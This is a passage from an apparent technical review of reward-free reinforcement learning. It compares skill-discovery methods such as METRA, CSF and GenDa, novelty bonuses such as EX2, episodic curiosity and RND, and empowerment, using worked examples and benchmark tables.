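Since φ outputs only a few numbers, training favours features of the state that can change a lot over time. A walking robot can swing a leg through its full range in a few time steps, but it can keep changing its position for hundreds of them. A two-number φ therefore tends to encode position and leave out the legs. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which it varies most. They prove that a simplified version of METRA is equivalent to this analysis with temporal distance as the measure of spread.

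Each training round collects episodes with random codes, adjusts φ to increase the reward while a penalty enforces the distance condition, and then updates the policy using the reward. Afterwards, a user can send the agent to a goal g without further training by giving it the code that points from φ(s) to φ(g).

### How METRA compared with earlier methods

Park and colleagues tested METRA in five simulated environments. An ant and a half cheetah received exact measurements of their state, while a quadruped, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen received 64 by 64 pixel images. They compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, though they didn't run every method in every environment. Of the earlier methods, four discover skills, including DIAYN and CIC, which adds an exploration bonus to mutual information. Six mainly explore, and one, LEXA, learns to reach goals.

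METRA was the only method whose skills moved the image-based quadruped and humanoid around in varied ways. LSD, an earlier method with a similar reward based on straight-line distance between states, learned to move the ant and half cheetah but failed with images, where that distance means little. The exploration methods mostly produced chaotic movements. They struggled even with the ant, because a robot with that many joints can keep reaching new combinations of angles without going anywhere.

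For the four robots that move around, the researchers measured coverage by position on the ground. This is close to what METRA's reward encourages, so the coverage results partly reflect the choice of measure. In the image-based environments, the floor changed colour from place to place so the agent could tell where it was. Tests on later tasks are better evidence that the skills are useful. When a second policy chose among frozen skills to earn a task reward, METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results on five tasks. METRA also did better than LEXA on all five goal-reaching tasks, although it had never trained on goals.

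### Ledges, loops and other limits

The distance between φ(s) and φ(s′) is the same in both directions, but temporal distance often isn't. If an agent can jump off a ledge in one step and needs 50 to climb back, the two states can be at most 1 apart in φ. The agent then earns a total reward of at most 1 for the climb, however difficult it is. Park and colleagues suggest replacing the straight-line distance in φ with one that can differ by direction.

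Setting ψ(z) = z also makes the reward favour moving in a straight line through the space of φ. The robot's actual movements can still be complicated, since φ is a neural network. With discrete codes, for example, METRA learned a backflip. But the rewards for a movement that ends where it began sum to zero.

*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) ran into this problem with a humanoid that has 69 degrees of freedom and learns from recorded human motions. The robot's observations describe its pose relative to its own body, so they return to their starting values after a full stride, and φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) is zero. Adding time or global position to the observations didn't help, because φ then encoded little besides the added variable. The researchers went back to DIAYN's reward, which a robot can keep earning while it repeats a movement. This reward worked only with the recordings, since neither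 DIAYN nor METRA alone learned motions that resembled them.

METRA's experiments did not include Atari games. A later method, Wayfarer, learns options for these games, but according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), it learns them while pursuing the task, whereas METRA learns skills before receiving a task. Wayfarer's success is therefore not evidence that METRA would work on Atari games.

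### The case for mutual information

METRA seemed to show that skill discovery should abandon mutual information. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that mutual information can explain most of its success. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.)

METRA doesn't fully enforce its own distance condition. It uses one penalty weight for all pairs of neighbouring states, which limits only the average squared length of a step in φ. After 20 million steps of training on the ant, this average was 0.9884, close to the limit of 1, but individual steps varied around it. Some steps can therefore earn more than 1 if others earn less, so the 100 in the corridor is a ceiling only when every step obeys the condition.

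They then compare the way METRA trains φ with a contrastive lower bound on mutual information, similar to the loss used in contrastive reinforcement learning. With Δ for the change φ(s′) − φ(s), the bound is

E[Δ·z] − E[ln E′ exp(Δ·z′)]

where E′ averages over random codes z′. The first term is METRA's objective. The second discourages φ from giving high scores to random codes. When Δ is small, the quantity inside the second average is close to ‖Δ‖²/(2d), where d is the number of dimensions. METRA's penalty has the same form, because it also grows with the squared length of Δ. For a step of length 1 in two dimensions, the exact value is 0.236 and the approximation gives 0.25, so the two losses are close at the step lengths METRA actually produces.

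METRA departs from mutual information in the policy's reward, which keeps only the first term, Δ·z. In the corridor, with codes −1 and +1, the two rewards for a step in the right direction are as follows.

| Length of step in φ | Probability of right code | Reward with both terms | METRA's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.68 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.69 | 3 |

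With both terms, the reward levels off at ln 2, as DIAYN's does, while METRA's keeps growing. Zheng and colleagues call the second term "anti-exploration" and describe leaving it out as adding an exploration bonus.

### Contrastive successor features

Zheng and colleagues turned this analysis into a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF). CSF trains φ on the contrastive bound and rewards the policy with Δ·z, as METRA does. They multiplied the bound's second term by 5 because this worked better. CSF does not need METRA's adjustable penalty.

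CSF also estimates the policy's return differently. The reward is a dot product with the code z, so the return is too. A network can therefore predict the successor features, which are the discounted sum of future changes in φ, and their dot product with z gives the value of an action.

In tests on the ant, replacing METRA's loss for φ with the contrastive one made no noticeable difference to coverage. Putting the anti-exploration term back into CSF's reward prevented CSF from discovering skills. The table above doesn't fully explain this complete failure, since longer steps still earn somewhat more reward when the reward includes both terms.

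The form of the score mattered just as much. CSF did very badly when the score came from a general network that processed s and s′ together, instead of from the difference φ(s′) − φ(s). This may be because, in the corridor, a general network can recognise the left-going skill from an agent that stands still one step to the left, so standing still earns the maximum. With the difference, standing still gives Δ = 0 and earns nothing.

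The full comparison used METRA's five environments and Robobin, where a robot arm reaches for and pushes objects. With ten training runs per method, CSF and METRA performed similarly overall.

| Test | CSF better | METRA better | Roughly equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Robobin | Quadruped | The other four |
| Reaching goals without further training | Ant | Quadruped, humanoid, kitchen | Half cheetah, Robobin |
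| Choosing skills for a task | Ant | Quadruped | Humanoid and two half-cheetah tasks |

The goal-reaching test measured how long the agent stayed at its goal, which is stricter than the usual test of whether it ever got there. In some environments, the methods also used codes of different sizes, so the learning rule was not the only difference. On the humanoid, for example, CSF used eight numbers and METRA used two.

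### What the dispute settles

CSF learns φ by maximising mutual information, and Zheng and colleagues describe the whole method that way, but its policy is trained on METRA's reward. Their own test shows that the full mutual information bound was a poor reward. The two papers are therefore consistent in practice: an agent needs a reason to do more than make its skills distinguishable. Zheng and colleagues do show that φ can be trained, and this reward derived, without the Wasserstein distance.

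The quality of a discriminator also depends on more than how much mutual information it captures. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi et al., 2025) proves that CSF can recover the true state behind the agent's observations, up to a linear transformation such as a rotation or a stretch. For example, a robot that sees a maze only through a camera could learn features that give its real position through a linear formula. The proof relies on the dot product and on skills that differ enough for an ideal discriminator to identify each one from a single step, so estimating mutual information well is not enough by itself. A policy that acts as randomly as possible doesn't meet the second condition, because its actions no longer depend on the code.

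The proof makes strong assumptions about the environment. Every step must change the true state by the same amount, and the changes must be centred on the direction of the code and evenly spread overall. Reizinger and colleagues defend the assumptions about direction by citing measurements by Zheng and colleagues, but Zheng and colleagues measured learned features rather than true states. Reizinger and colleagues' own experiments on simulated robots support the conclusion, with both exact measurements and images as input.

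### Choosing the distance

METRA's reward can use other distances, and each one encourages different behaviour. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a shared objective in which the distance can be swapped. In the version that Cathomen and colleagues describe, LSD limits a change in φ to at most the straight-line distance between the two states, CSD to a distance that accounts for controllability, and METRA to 1 per time step. Distance can also be measured with language, so that skills differ in ways that people would describe differently.

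A designer who picks a distance also decides which differences between behaviours count. In the corridor, straight-line distance and temporal distance agree. But if a wall separates two nearby positions, the straight-line distance is still small, while the temporal distance is the length of the detour. Temporal distance requires less knowledge of the sensors, but it still favours behaviour that takes the agent far away over behaviour that changes something small.

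Another approach measures the distance between the places that different skills visit, without using φ. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 method that pushes each policy away from its closest neighbour, and a 2025 method, WSEP, that compares a new skill with mixtures of the old ones. Comparing with mixtures can show that a skill visits nowhere new. If two skills already go to the left and right ends of the corridor, a third that goes to each end half the time is different from both, but its distance from an equal mixture of them is zero.

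### Repetition and symmetry

In *Periodic Skill Discovery*, Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) address movements that return to their starting point. They argue that METRA strongly favors fast movement, because it covers the most distance, and gives the agent no reason to vary its rhythm. Their method, PSD, uses a number L as the code and trains the encoder to place states that are L steps apart on opposite sides of a circle with diameter L. A complete cycle then takes 2L steps. With L = 20, the ant repeated its movement about every 40 steps, or five times in 200.

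PSD's reward is highest when each step moves the agent L sin(π/2L) around the circle, which is 1.57 for L = 20. Unlike with METRA's reward, a larger step earns less. The researchers tested the skills on a half cheetah that had to jump over irregularly placed hurdles. PSD had an average return of 3.8, compared with 1.9 for METRA and 0.6 for DIAYN. Every method also received an extra reward for moving forward, so these scores don't come from unlabelled rewards alone. Without that extra reward, PSD can be combined with METRA by adding their rewards, so that one code sets the direction and the other the rhythm.

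An agent can use symmetry to avoid learning the same skill many times. An ant that can walk north shouldn't have to learn separately to walk east, because its body and the flat ground look the same after a quarter turn. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the environment, the starting states, the codes and the distance all have such a symmetry, at least one best solution has it too. In that solution, turning the state and the code together turns the agent's actions in the same way, so the method can search only among symmetric solutions without giving up the best score.

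Chang and colleagues built symmetry under quarter turns into the networks for the ant, and symmetry under left–right reflection into those for an image-based quadruped. In both cases, the skills covered more ground than METRA's and took less experience to learn. A person has to specify the symmetry in advance, and the images must have the same symmetry, so the researchers redesigned the quadruped's coloured floor to look the same after a reflection.

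### Skills that depend on the starting place

METRA and CSF can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the distance. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* that a code's meaning drifts during training. An old episode in memory is still stored with the code that produced it, but φ has changed and may now place the same path in a different direction. The policy then trains on an outdated label. This makes it harder to learn more from each piece of experience, and METRA already makes only one update per 16 steps on the quadruped and humanoid.

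Their method, GenDa, adapts hindsight relabelling to this problem. It relabels each stored episode with the code that points from the episode's first state to its last under a recent version of φ. With relabelling alone, φ could fit its own labels perfectly by making every episode point the same way, so an extra term pushes the directions of different episodes apart.

GenDa also hides from the policy the information that φ already encodes, which is mostly the robot's position. METRA's robots always start training from the same spot, and their policies can come to rely on it. When the researchers moved the starting point, the same skill code no longer produced the same path.

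The table below shows how often robots with exact state measurements reached randomly chosen goals. A second policy chose among the frozen skills, and each figure is an average over four training runs.

| Robot and starting point | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid, random start | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Quadruped, usual start | 50% | 81% | 78% |
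| Quadruped, random start | 1% | 4% | 35% |
| Dog, usual start | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Fish, usual start | 0% | 0% | 79% |

METRA did better than CSF on the quadruped from its usual start, as in Zheng and colleagues' tests. On the humanoid, CSF's results varied too much between runs to tell which method was better. Both almost always failed from random starts, while GenDa, which uses METRA's distance and the same basic reward, often succeeded. For these tasks, the choice between METRA and CSF mattered much less than keeping the codes up to date and making the policy independent of the agent's location.

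GenDa still has METRA's bias toward large movements. The researchers say this hinders precise manipulation, where a robot may need to move an object only slightly. They suggest combining GenDa with PSD so that skills can vary in size as well as direction.

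## Telling new states from familiar ones

METRA gets an agent to explore by rewarding distance. A more direct approach is to reward the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. On a small grid, the agent can count its visits to each cell and receive a bonus of 1/√N for a cell it has visited N times. Counting fails with camera images because the agent almost never sees the same image twice. A classifier can provide a substitute for the count.

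### Estimating visit counts with a classifier

*EX2* (Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine, 2017) trains a classifier to separate the agent's current state, the "exemplar", from its past states. Half of the training examples are copies of the exemplar, and half come from a store of past states. If the exemplar is new, the two halves are easy to separate. If the agent has often been there before, copies of the same state appear in both halves, and the classifier can't reliably assign a copy to the correct half.

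Let P be the share of past states that are identical to the exemplar, and D the probability the classifier gives that a copy came from the exemplar half. For each copy in that half, there are on average P copies in the other, so together they contribute an amount proportional to

log D + P log(1 − D)

to the quantity that training maximises. The slope is zero when 1/D = P/(1 − D), which gives

D = 1/(1 + P), so P = (1 − D)/D

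With n past states in the store, the estimated number of visits is N = nP.

Suppose the store holds 1,000 states from the five-by-five grid, of which 250 are the starting cell and 10 are the top-right corner. The best classifier gives D = 0.8 for the starting cell and 0.99 for the corner. The formula converts these values back to counts of 250 and 10, which give bonuses of 0.06 and 0.32. For rare states, a small error in D can change the estimated count a lot. If the classifier gave 0.98 for the corner instead of 0.99, the count would double to about 20.

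In their experiments, Fu and colleagues use the bonus −ln P, which equals the classifier's log-odds, ln(D/(1 − D)). The bonus is 1.4 for the starting cell and 4.6 for the corner.

With images, a powerful classifier could separate almost any state from all the others, so D would be close to 1 everywhere and every state would seem new. To prevent this, the researchers add random noise to the compressed code that the classifier works from. Similar images then become hard to separate, so they share a count. The researchers also use one network that takes the exemplar as an input, instead of training a new classifier for every state.

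EX2 adds its bonus to the task reward. In a first-person maze from the game Doom, where the agent had to pass through eight rooms to find the goal, EX2 scored 0.79, while the best earlier method scored 0.44. On two of three Atari games with simpler images, EX2 roughly matched a method that counts hashed images. It scored twice as much as that method on the third.

### Comparing the present with a memory

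Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, also use a classifier, but train it to recognise whether two observations are close in time. Pairs at most five steps apart are positive examples, and pairs much further apart are negative ones. The agent earns a reward for being far from everything it remembers. Mezghani and colleagues later used the same kind of classifier to reward an agent for being near its goal.

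The memory starts each episode empty and holds up to 200 observations. At every step, the classifier compares the current observation with each one in memory and estimates the probability that the two are close. The 90th percentile of these probabilities is the similarity score C, and the bonus is

b = α(β − C)

In the maze experiments, α was 0.03 and β was 0.5. An observation with a similarity of 0.1 therefore gives a bonus of 0.012, and one with a similarity of 0.9 gives a bonus of −0.012. The agent adds an observation to memory only if its bonus is positive. Without this rule, the previous step would always be in memory and nothing would count as new.

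In randomly generated mazes with no task reward, this agent scored 475 on a measure of the area it covered. An agent with no reward of any kind scored 191. An agent using ICM, which rewards the agent for failing to predict the next observation, scored only 72. It spent its time firing its gun, which changed the picture in ways it couldn't predict. When the researchers removed the firing action, it still scored only 87, apparently because it stayed near walls with varied textures.

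### Random network distillation

ICM does not discriminate among states, and neither does random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced. RND uses two networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and turns each observation x into a list of numbers. The predictor f̂ trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers, and its error is the reward:

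r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

In RND, a predictor learns to copy the outputs of a random network, without separating classes or rejecting wrong answers. Its error is the reward, which indicates novelty only because networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on. If the predictor copied the random network perfectly on every input, no reward would be left to drive exploration. Burda and colleagues found that ordinary training doesn't generalise that well, but *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the fading of the reward as a serious drawback of RND, along with the method's dependence on how the random network is set up.

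Agents trained with RND made unusual progress on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. One agent found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level without access to the game's score. Agents that also received the score averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the RND bonus and 4,753 for an average human player.

These agents developed a habit that the researchers call "dancing with skulls". After collecting all the points they knew how to get, they kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Dangerous situations are hard to stay in, so they are rare in the agent's experience, which may keep the novelty reward for them high. RND also struggled with long-term plans. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors that give points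 immediately, which it rarely did.

### A screen of random noise

Suppose one wall of a maze is a screen that shows new random noise at every step. An agent that explores well should eventually stop watching the screen.

According to the formula, EX2 would keep giving a high bonus for noise however long the agent has been watching, because a new noise pattern is never identical to an earlier one and P stays near 0. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that an overfitted classifier gives every new state a high bonus. Adding more noise to the classifier's code could make all the patterns look alike, but it could also do the same to places the agent should tell apart.

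Reachability is a better defence against noise, since each noise pattern is one step away from the last. Savinov and colleagues tested this in a maze where each visit to the goal earned 10 points and noise covered a quarter of the agent's view. In one version the noise changed constantly, and in another it changed only when the agent took a special action.

| Agent | No noise | Constant noise | Noise on demand |
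|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 27.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| ICM | 23.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Reachability, classifier trained first | 26.2 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Reachability, classifier trained alongside | 41.6 | 28.2 | 18.9 |

Constant noise lowered the reachability agents' scores by about 30% and ICM's by 68%. The score of the agent without a bonus also fell by 57%, although that agent had no incentive to seek out noise. Much of the decline must therefore have come from the noise making the maze harder to see or learn.

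RND handles noisy screens differently. It predicts the output of a target network, which is always the same for the same picture and so is predictable in principle, unlike the next picture on a noisy screen. This helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where the game sometimes repeats the player's last action at random. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next observation kept moving between two rooms, because it could never tell whether its next step would take it through the door.

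Each fresh noise pattern is still an image the predictor has never trained on, so the prediction error can stay high for a long time. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) measured RND's reward in a maze where the agent could watch a noisy television at any time, and found that the reward was highest at the television. RND did no better in this maze than an agent with no bonus.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) compared several methods on mountain car, with task rewards only at three randomly chosen places. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. RND's coverage fell from 45.5% of the possible states to 28.0%. The coverage of EDT, a newer method based on temporal distance, fell from 82.2% to 53.5%, so measuring novelty in time steps does not fully prevent distraction by noise either.

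Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring, rewards the agent when its prediction model improves. The model makes large errors on noise, but training doesn't reduce them, so the reward for observing noise tends towards zero. When noise was added, coverage fell only from 76.5% to 67.0%. That was the highest coverage of any method with noise, though four others covered more without it. Hou and colleagues still describe exploration around sources of noise as an open problem.

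### Why skill discriminators discourage exploration

Discriminators in skill discovery, such as VIC's inference network, have nearly the opposite problem, because they make new states unattractive. In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) analysed the reward for an agent with N skills and perfect estimates of how its current skills behave. The agent can earn up to ln N in a familiar state, but it earns 0 in a state that no skill has visited. In practice, the discriminator can also be confidently wrong about a new state, which makes the reward negative.

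Because the agent stays away from unfamiliar states, the discriminator never gets the examples it needs to improve. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) call this pessimistic exploration in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*. They point out that a discriminator can be uncertain because several skills visit the same state, in which case the policy needs to change, or because it has too little data, in which case the agent should go back and collect more. The standard reward does not distinguish between these cases.

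They showed the problem in a grid with four rooms and 104 cells, where the agent had 20 steps per episode and could in theory learn 103 skills. They measured the number of skills as 2 to the power of the average reward in bits. Standard skill discovery never learned more than 30 skills and barely left the first room.

### Rewarding disagreement

Strouse and colleagues' remedy, DISDAIN, trains several discriminators with different starting weights and rewards the agent where they disagree:

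bonus = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Suppose there are two skills and two discriminators. In a new state, one discriminator gives the skills probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. The average prediction is 0.5 for each skill, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the bonus is 0.53 bits. In a familiar state that both skills visit equally often, both discriminators give each skill a probability of 0.5. The bonus is then 1 − 1 = 0, even though neither discriminator can identify the skill.

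With this bonus, agents explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, reaching around 90 in the best runs. A bonus based on visit counts worked about as well on this small grid. Across 57 Atari games, where exact counting is impractical, DISDAIN increased the number of skills but an RND bonus did not. The best weight for the RND bonus was close to zero. Strouse and colleagues suggest that RND is better suited to fixed task rewards than to the reward for skills, which keeps changing as the discriminator learns.

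*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) argues that this bonus can run out. When one skill reaches a new room, the discriminators soon learn to agree about it, so skills still stuck near the start earn a smaller bonus for going there.

### Exploring first and learning skills afterwards

Campos and colleagues separate exploration from skill learning. Their method, EDL, first gathers a varied collection of states. It then trains a variational autoencoder, which compresses each state into a code and reconstructs the state from it, so each code comes to stand for a region of the collection. Finally, the policy learns to reach those regions, with the reward

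r = ln q(s | z)

where q(s | z) is the probability that the autoencoder assigns to state s under code z. The autoencoder no longer changes at this stage, so the reward for a distant state is high from the start if the state fits the code, even if the policy has never been there.

In a maze with narrow passages, skills from the standard methods mostly stayed in the first room and went no further than a policy with random weights. EDL's skills covered much more of the maze. But the hard part of EDL is its first stage, which needs either someone who can supply valid states or an agent that already explores well.

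### Rewarding the entropy of states

One way to train such an agent is to maximise the entropy of the states it visits, H(S), which is largest when it visits all states equally often. Entropy is the average of −ln p(s), so it is closely related to EX2's bonus, which uses the share of past states in place of p(s).

Rewarding entropy does not require a classifier or an estimate of p(s). The agent's reward can instead be the logarithm of the distance from its state to the nearest states in its past experience. The reward is low in crowded regions, where the neighbours are close. If the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward rises by ln 4, or about 1.39.

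Laskin, Liu and colleagues, in *Contrastive Intrinsic Control for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, combined this reward with a skill discriminator in 2022. Their method, CIC, starts from the mutual information between a skill z and a transition τ, which is a pair of consecutive states:

I(τ; z) = H(τ) − H(τ | z)

The discriminator handles the second term. It uses a contrastive loss, like the one in contrastive reinforcement learning, to learn embeddings of transitions and skills by picking out the transition that goes with each skill. The reward handles the first term by measuring how far each transition is from its neighbours in the embedding space.

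The agent therefore gets no direct reward for being recognisable and no penalty for reaching an unfamiliar state. The discriminator affects the reward only by shaping the embedding in which CIC measures distance. It can also handle skill codes of 64 numbers, which performed best, while earlier methods used far fewer.

### The Unsupervised RL Benchmark

CIC was a response to poor results on a shared benchmark that Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) introduced in *URLB*. An agent first practises without a task reward (for 2 million steps in the main comparison), then has 100,000 steps to learn a task with one. The twelve tasks are divided among a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a robot arm. None of the eight methods in the original study solved the benchmark, and skill-discovery methods did worse than those that reward prediction errors or state entropy.

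Episode length explains part of this. *Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control* (Laskin, 2022) compares agents on two versions of the one-legged hopper. In one, the episode ends when the robot loses its balance. DIAYN hopped better than ICM in this version, but an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step did better than both. In the other version, episodes have a fixed length, as in the benchmark's tasks, and both DIAYN and the constant-reward agent scored almost nothing. This supports Božić and colleagues' suspicion that DIAYN's hopping owed a lot to the rule for ending episodes.

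CIC scored 79% higher than the next-best skill method and 18% higher than the next-best method of any kind. Like the other skill methods, it used the first 4,000 steps with the task reward to choose a skill, then trained that skill further.

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal scores on the camera-image version of the benchmark, using an agent that learns a model of its environment. It also notes that the environment hardly changes between practice and test, which favours such models. High scores on the benchmark are therefore weak evidence that an agent could adapt to a new environment. In METRA's later comparison, CIC did not learn varied ways of moving a quadruped or humanoid around from image input.

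### Choosing rare goals

Exploration also matters for agents that practise reaching goals. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) starts from the mutual information between goals and final states, H(G) − H(G | S). Goal-reaching methods reduce the second term, but DISCERN and many others leave the first out of the objective. If an agent on the five-by-five grid practises reaching only two neighbouring cells, the mutual information is at most 1 bit, even if it reaches both perfectly. With all 25 cells as equally likely goals, it could be 4.6 bits.

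Maximising state entropy alone has the opposite flaw, because the agent would visit every state but a user would have no way to send it to a particular one.

With images, the agent can't simply draw goals evenly from all possible states, because it doesn't know which images show real situations. Skew-Fit draws them from past experience and gives more weight to rare states. It trains a generative model to estimate the density q(s) of each state, then weights the state by

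w(s) = q(s)^α, with α between −1 and 0

Suppose the agent has spent 80% of its time in one room, 16% in a second and 4% in a third. With α = −1, each room supplies a third of the goals. With α = −0.5, the shares are 60%, 27% and 13%. If the agent reaches its goals, these become the shares of its experience in the next round, and reweighting them again gives 47%, 31% and 22%. Setting α to −0.5 evens out the shares more slowly but depends less on accurate density estimates, which are hardest to make for rare states.

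Pong and colleagues prove that the goals become evenly spread over all reachable states under certain conditions, one of which is that the states the agent reaches are at least as varied as its goals. An agent that ignored its goals and stayed put would not meet this condition, so choosing rare goals works only if the agent also learns to reach them. A real robot trained with Skew-Fit learned to open a door from camera images in about five hours, without a hand-written reward. Goals drawn evenly from past states would mostly have shown the door closed, whereas Skew-Fit made the robot practise opening it more often.

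DISCERN's second goal buffer also favours unusual images, but only mildly, and it measures how unusual they are by pixel distance. A noisy screen could mislead both DISCERN and Skew-Fit, since fresh noise always looks rare and the agent can't reproduce it as a goal. Such goals don't increase mutual information, because they raise H(G) and H(G | S) by the same amount. Skew-Fit loses this protection when it chooses goals by H(G) alone.

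Agents can explore widely without an explicit preference for rare states. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, agents with a single hard goal did so without any novelty bonus.

### Recent work on exploration without rewards

Research since 2025 has mostly refined these ideas. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the output of RND's target network from a normal distribution, aiming to make the bonus more consistent and allow a precise analysis of how it shrinks. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) places many coverage objectives in one mathematical family. In all of them, each repeat visit to a state-action pair adds less than the last, and a designer can give more weight to pairs that are harder to learn about.

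*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) introduces ROVER, which trains a policy to spread its visits over a chosen target. The researchers tested it on a ball in a U-shaped maze for 250,000 training steps. ROVER covered more of the maze than the other methods tested, whether it learned from exact measurements or from images.

With exact measurements, the state includes the ball's velocity, but the researchers set ROVER to count only position. Two visits to the same place at different speeds therefore count as one. Otherwise, an agent could keep finding new states by varying its speed in a corner it has already visited.

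## Empowerment: how many outcomes an agent can bring about

Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent could choose between from its present state, whether or not it ever brings them about. It differs from coverage measures, which count the states the agent visits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a motivation that doesn't depend on any particular task.

### Four outcomes and a dead end

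To define empowerment, think of the environment as a communication channel. The agent puts in a sequence of actions A, and T steps later a state S_T comes out. The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry, so the empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

where the maximum is over all the ways of choosing action sequences at random. These random choices serve only to calculate E(s). As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain, an agent driven by empowerment doesn't have to act on them.

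At the centre of the five-by-five grid, the agent's four moves lead to four different cells. If it picks each move equally often, the mutual information is 2 bits, as in the example with four corner goals. This is the maximum for four outcomes, so the empowerment is 2 bits. In a dead end, such as a pit the agent can't climb out of, every action leads to the same state. The outcome is certain before the agent acts, so the empowerment is 0 bits.

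An outcome adds less to empowerment when the agent can't bring it about reliably. If each move worked 70% of the time and otherwise sent the agent to one of the other three cells at random, the empowerment of the central cell would fall from 2 bits to 0.64 bits.

In a deterministic environment, E(s) is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, as Mohamed and Rezende show in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. With two moves from the centre, the agent can end in any of nine cells, which gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Choosing uniformly among the 16 possible sequences gives only 3 bits, because four of them lead back to the start. To reach the maximum, the agent has to use those four less often, so that all nine cells are equally likely.

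The standard exact method for computing empowerment, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, goes through every sequence of actions. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 95 trillion of 20 steps. Mohamed and Rezende instead use a variational lower bound, with a network that infers the actions from the first and last states. In a small two-room maze, their estimates from images closely tracked the exact values.

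### Learning more options, or moving to where there are more

Goal-reaching and skill discovery teach an agent to reach more states from wherever it is. Gregor and colleagues trained an agent with the second version of VIC, which has no codes, in a six-by-six grid with three movable blocks. The agent first learned to go to different cells and later to push the blocks around. Its mutual information reached 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 distinguishable outcomes. In another test, the agent saw pictures of two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either digit, while the environment chose a random picture of the new digit. Its mutual information corresponded to 99.5 outcomes, nearly all of the 100 possible pairs, although billions of images could appear.

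An empowerment-seeking agent instead treats E(s) as the reward for being in s, so it moves toward states from which it can bring about more outcomes. Mohamed and Rezende's agent looked five steps ahead and took the action predicted to give the highest empowerment next. In an empty room, empowerment was nearly the same everywhere except by the walls. It was lower near a fixed box and higher near a movable one. In two rooms separated by a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked up the key, and then highest near the door.

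When lava flowed through a maze, the agent built a wall to stop it. In a simulation with a predator, the agent learned to keep away from the predator. Both lava and predators reset the agent when they caught it, which took away its choice of where to end up, so it learned to avoid them without being told they were bad.

An agent benefits from moving to a promising state only if it can exploit it. A keypad that opens any of 1,000 doors gives an agent nearly 10 bits of empowerment if it knows the codes, but very little if it doesn't. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. Gregor and colleagues argue that the agent should aim for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, so it has to discover its options while it compares states.

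### The dangerous grid world

The formula for E(s) assumes open-loop choices, meaning the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions before it starts. With closed-loop choices, the agent picks each action after observing the current state. Gregor and colleagues built a "dangerous" grid world to show how inaccurate open-loop estimates of a state's empowerment can be.

A narrow corridor leads into an open square whose cells alternate in colour like those of a chessboard. Only left and right are safe on one colour, and only up and down on the other. Any other action sends the agent to a trap, where it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Even a safe move sometimes leaves the agent where it was.

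An agent that observes its cell can always pick a safe move, but one following a fixed plan soon loses track of which colour it is on. If a safe move fails to move the agent 20% of the time, each move after the first in the best plan has a 20% chance of being wrong. A six-move plan therefore avoids the trap only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time.

Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact open-loop empowerment of every cell for plans of one to six moves. It was low inside the square and fell as the plans got longer, so an agent that maximised it would stay in the corridor. Their closed-loop agent learned options throughout the square. They compared the open-loop agent to someone who plans every step of a walk through a city and then follows the plan regardless of traffic.

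Open-loop plans also do badly in environments without traps. The researchers trained the same algorithm with and without access to the states along the way, in ordinary grids where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. The table gives each agent's mutual information as the equivalent number of distinguishable outcomes.

| Grid | Steps | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
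| Open, 6 by 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open, 10 by 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 15 by 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

### What randomness does to the estimate

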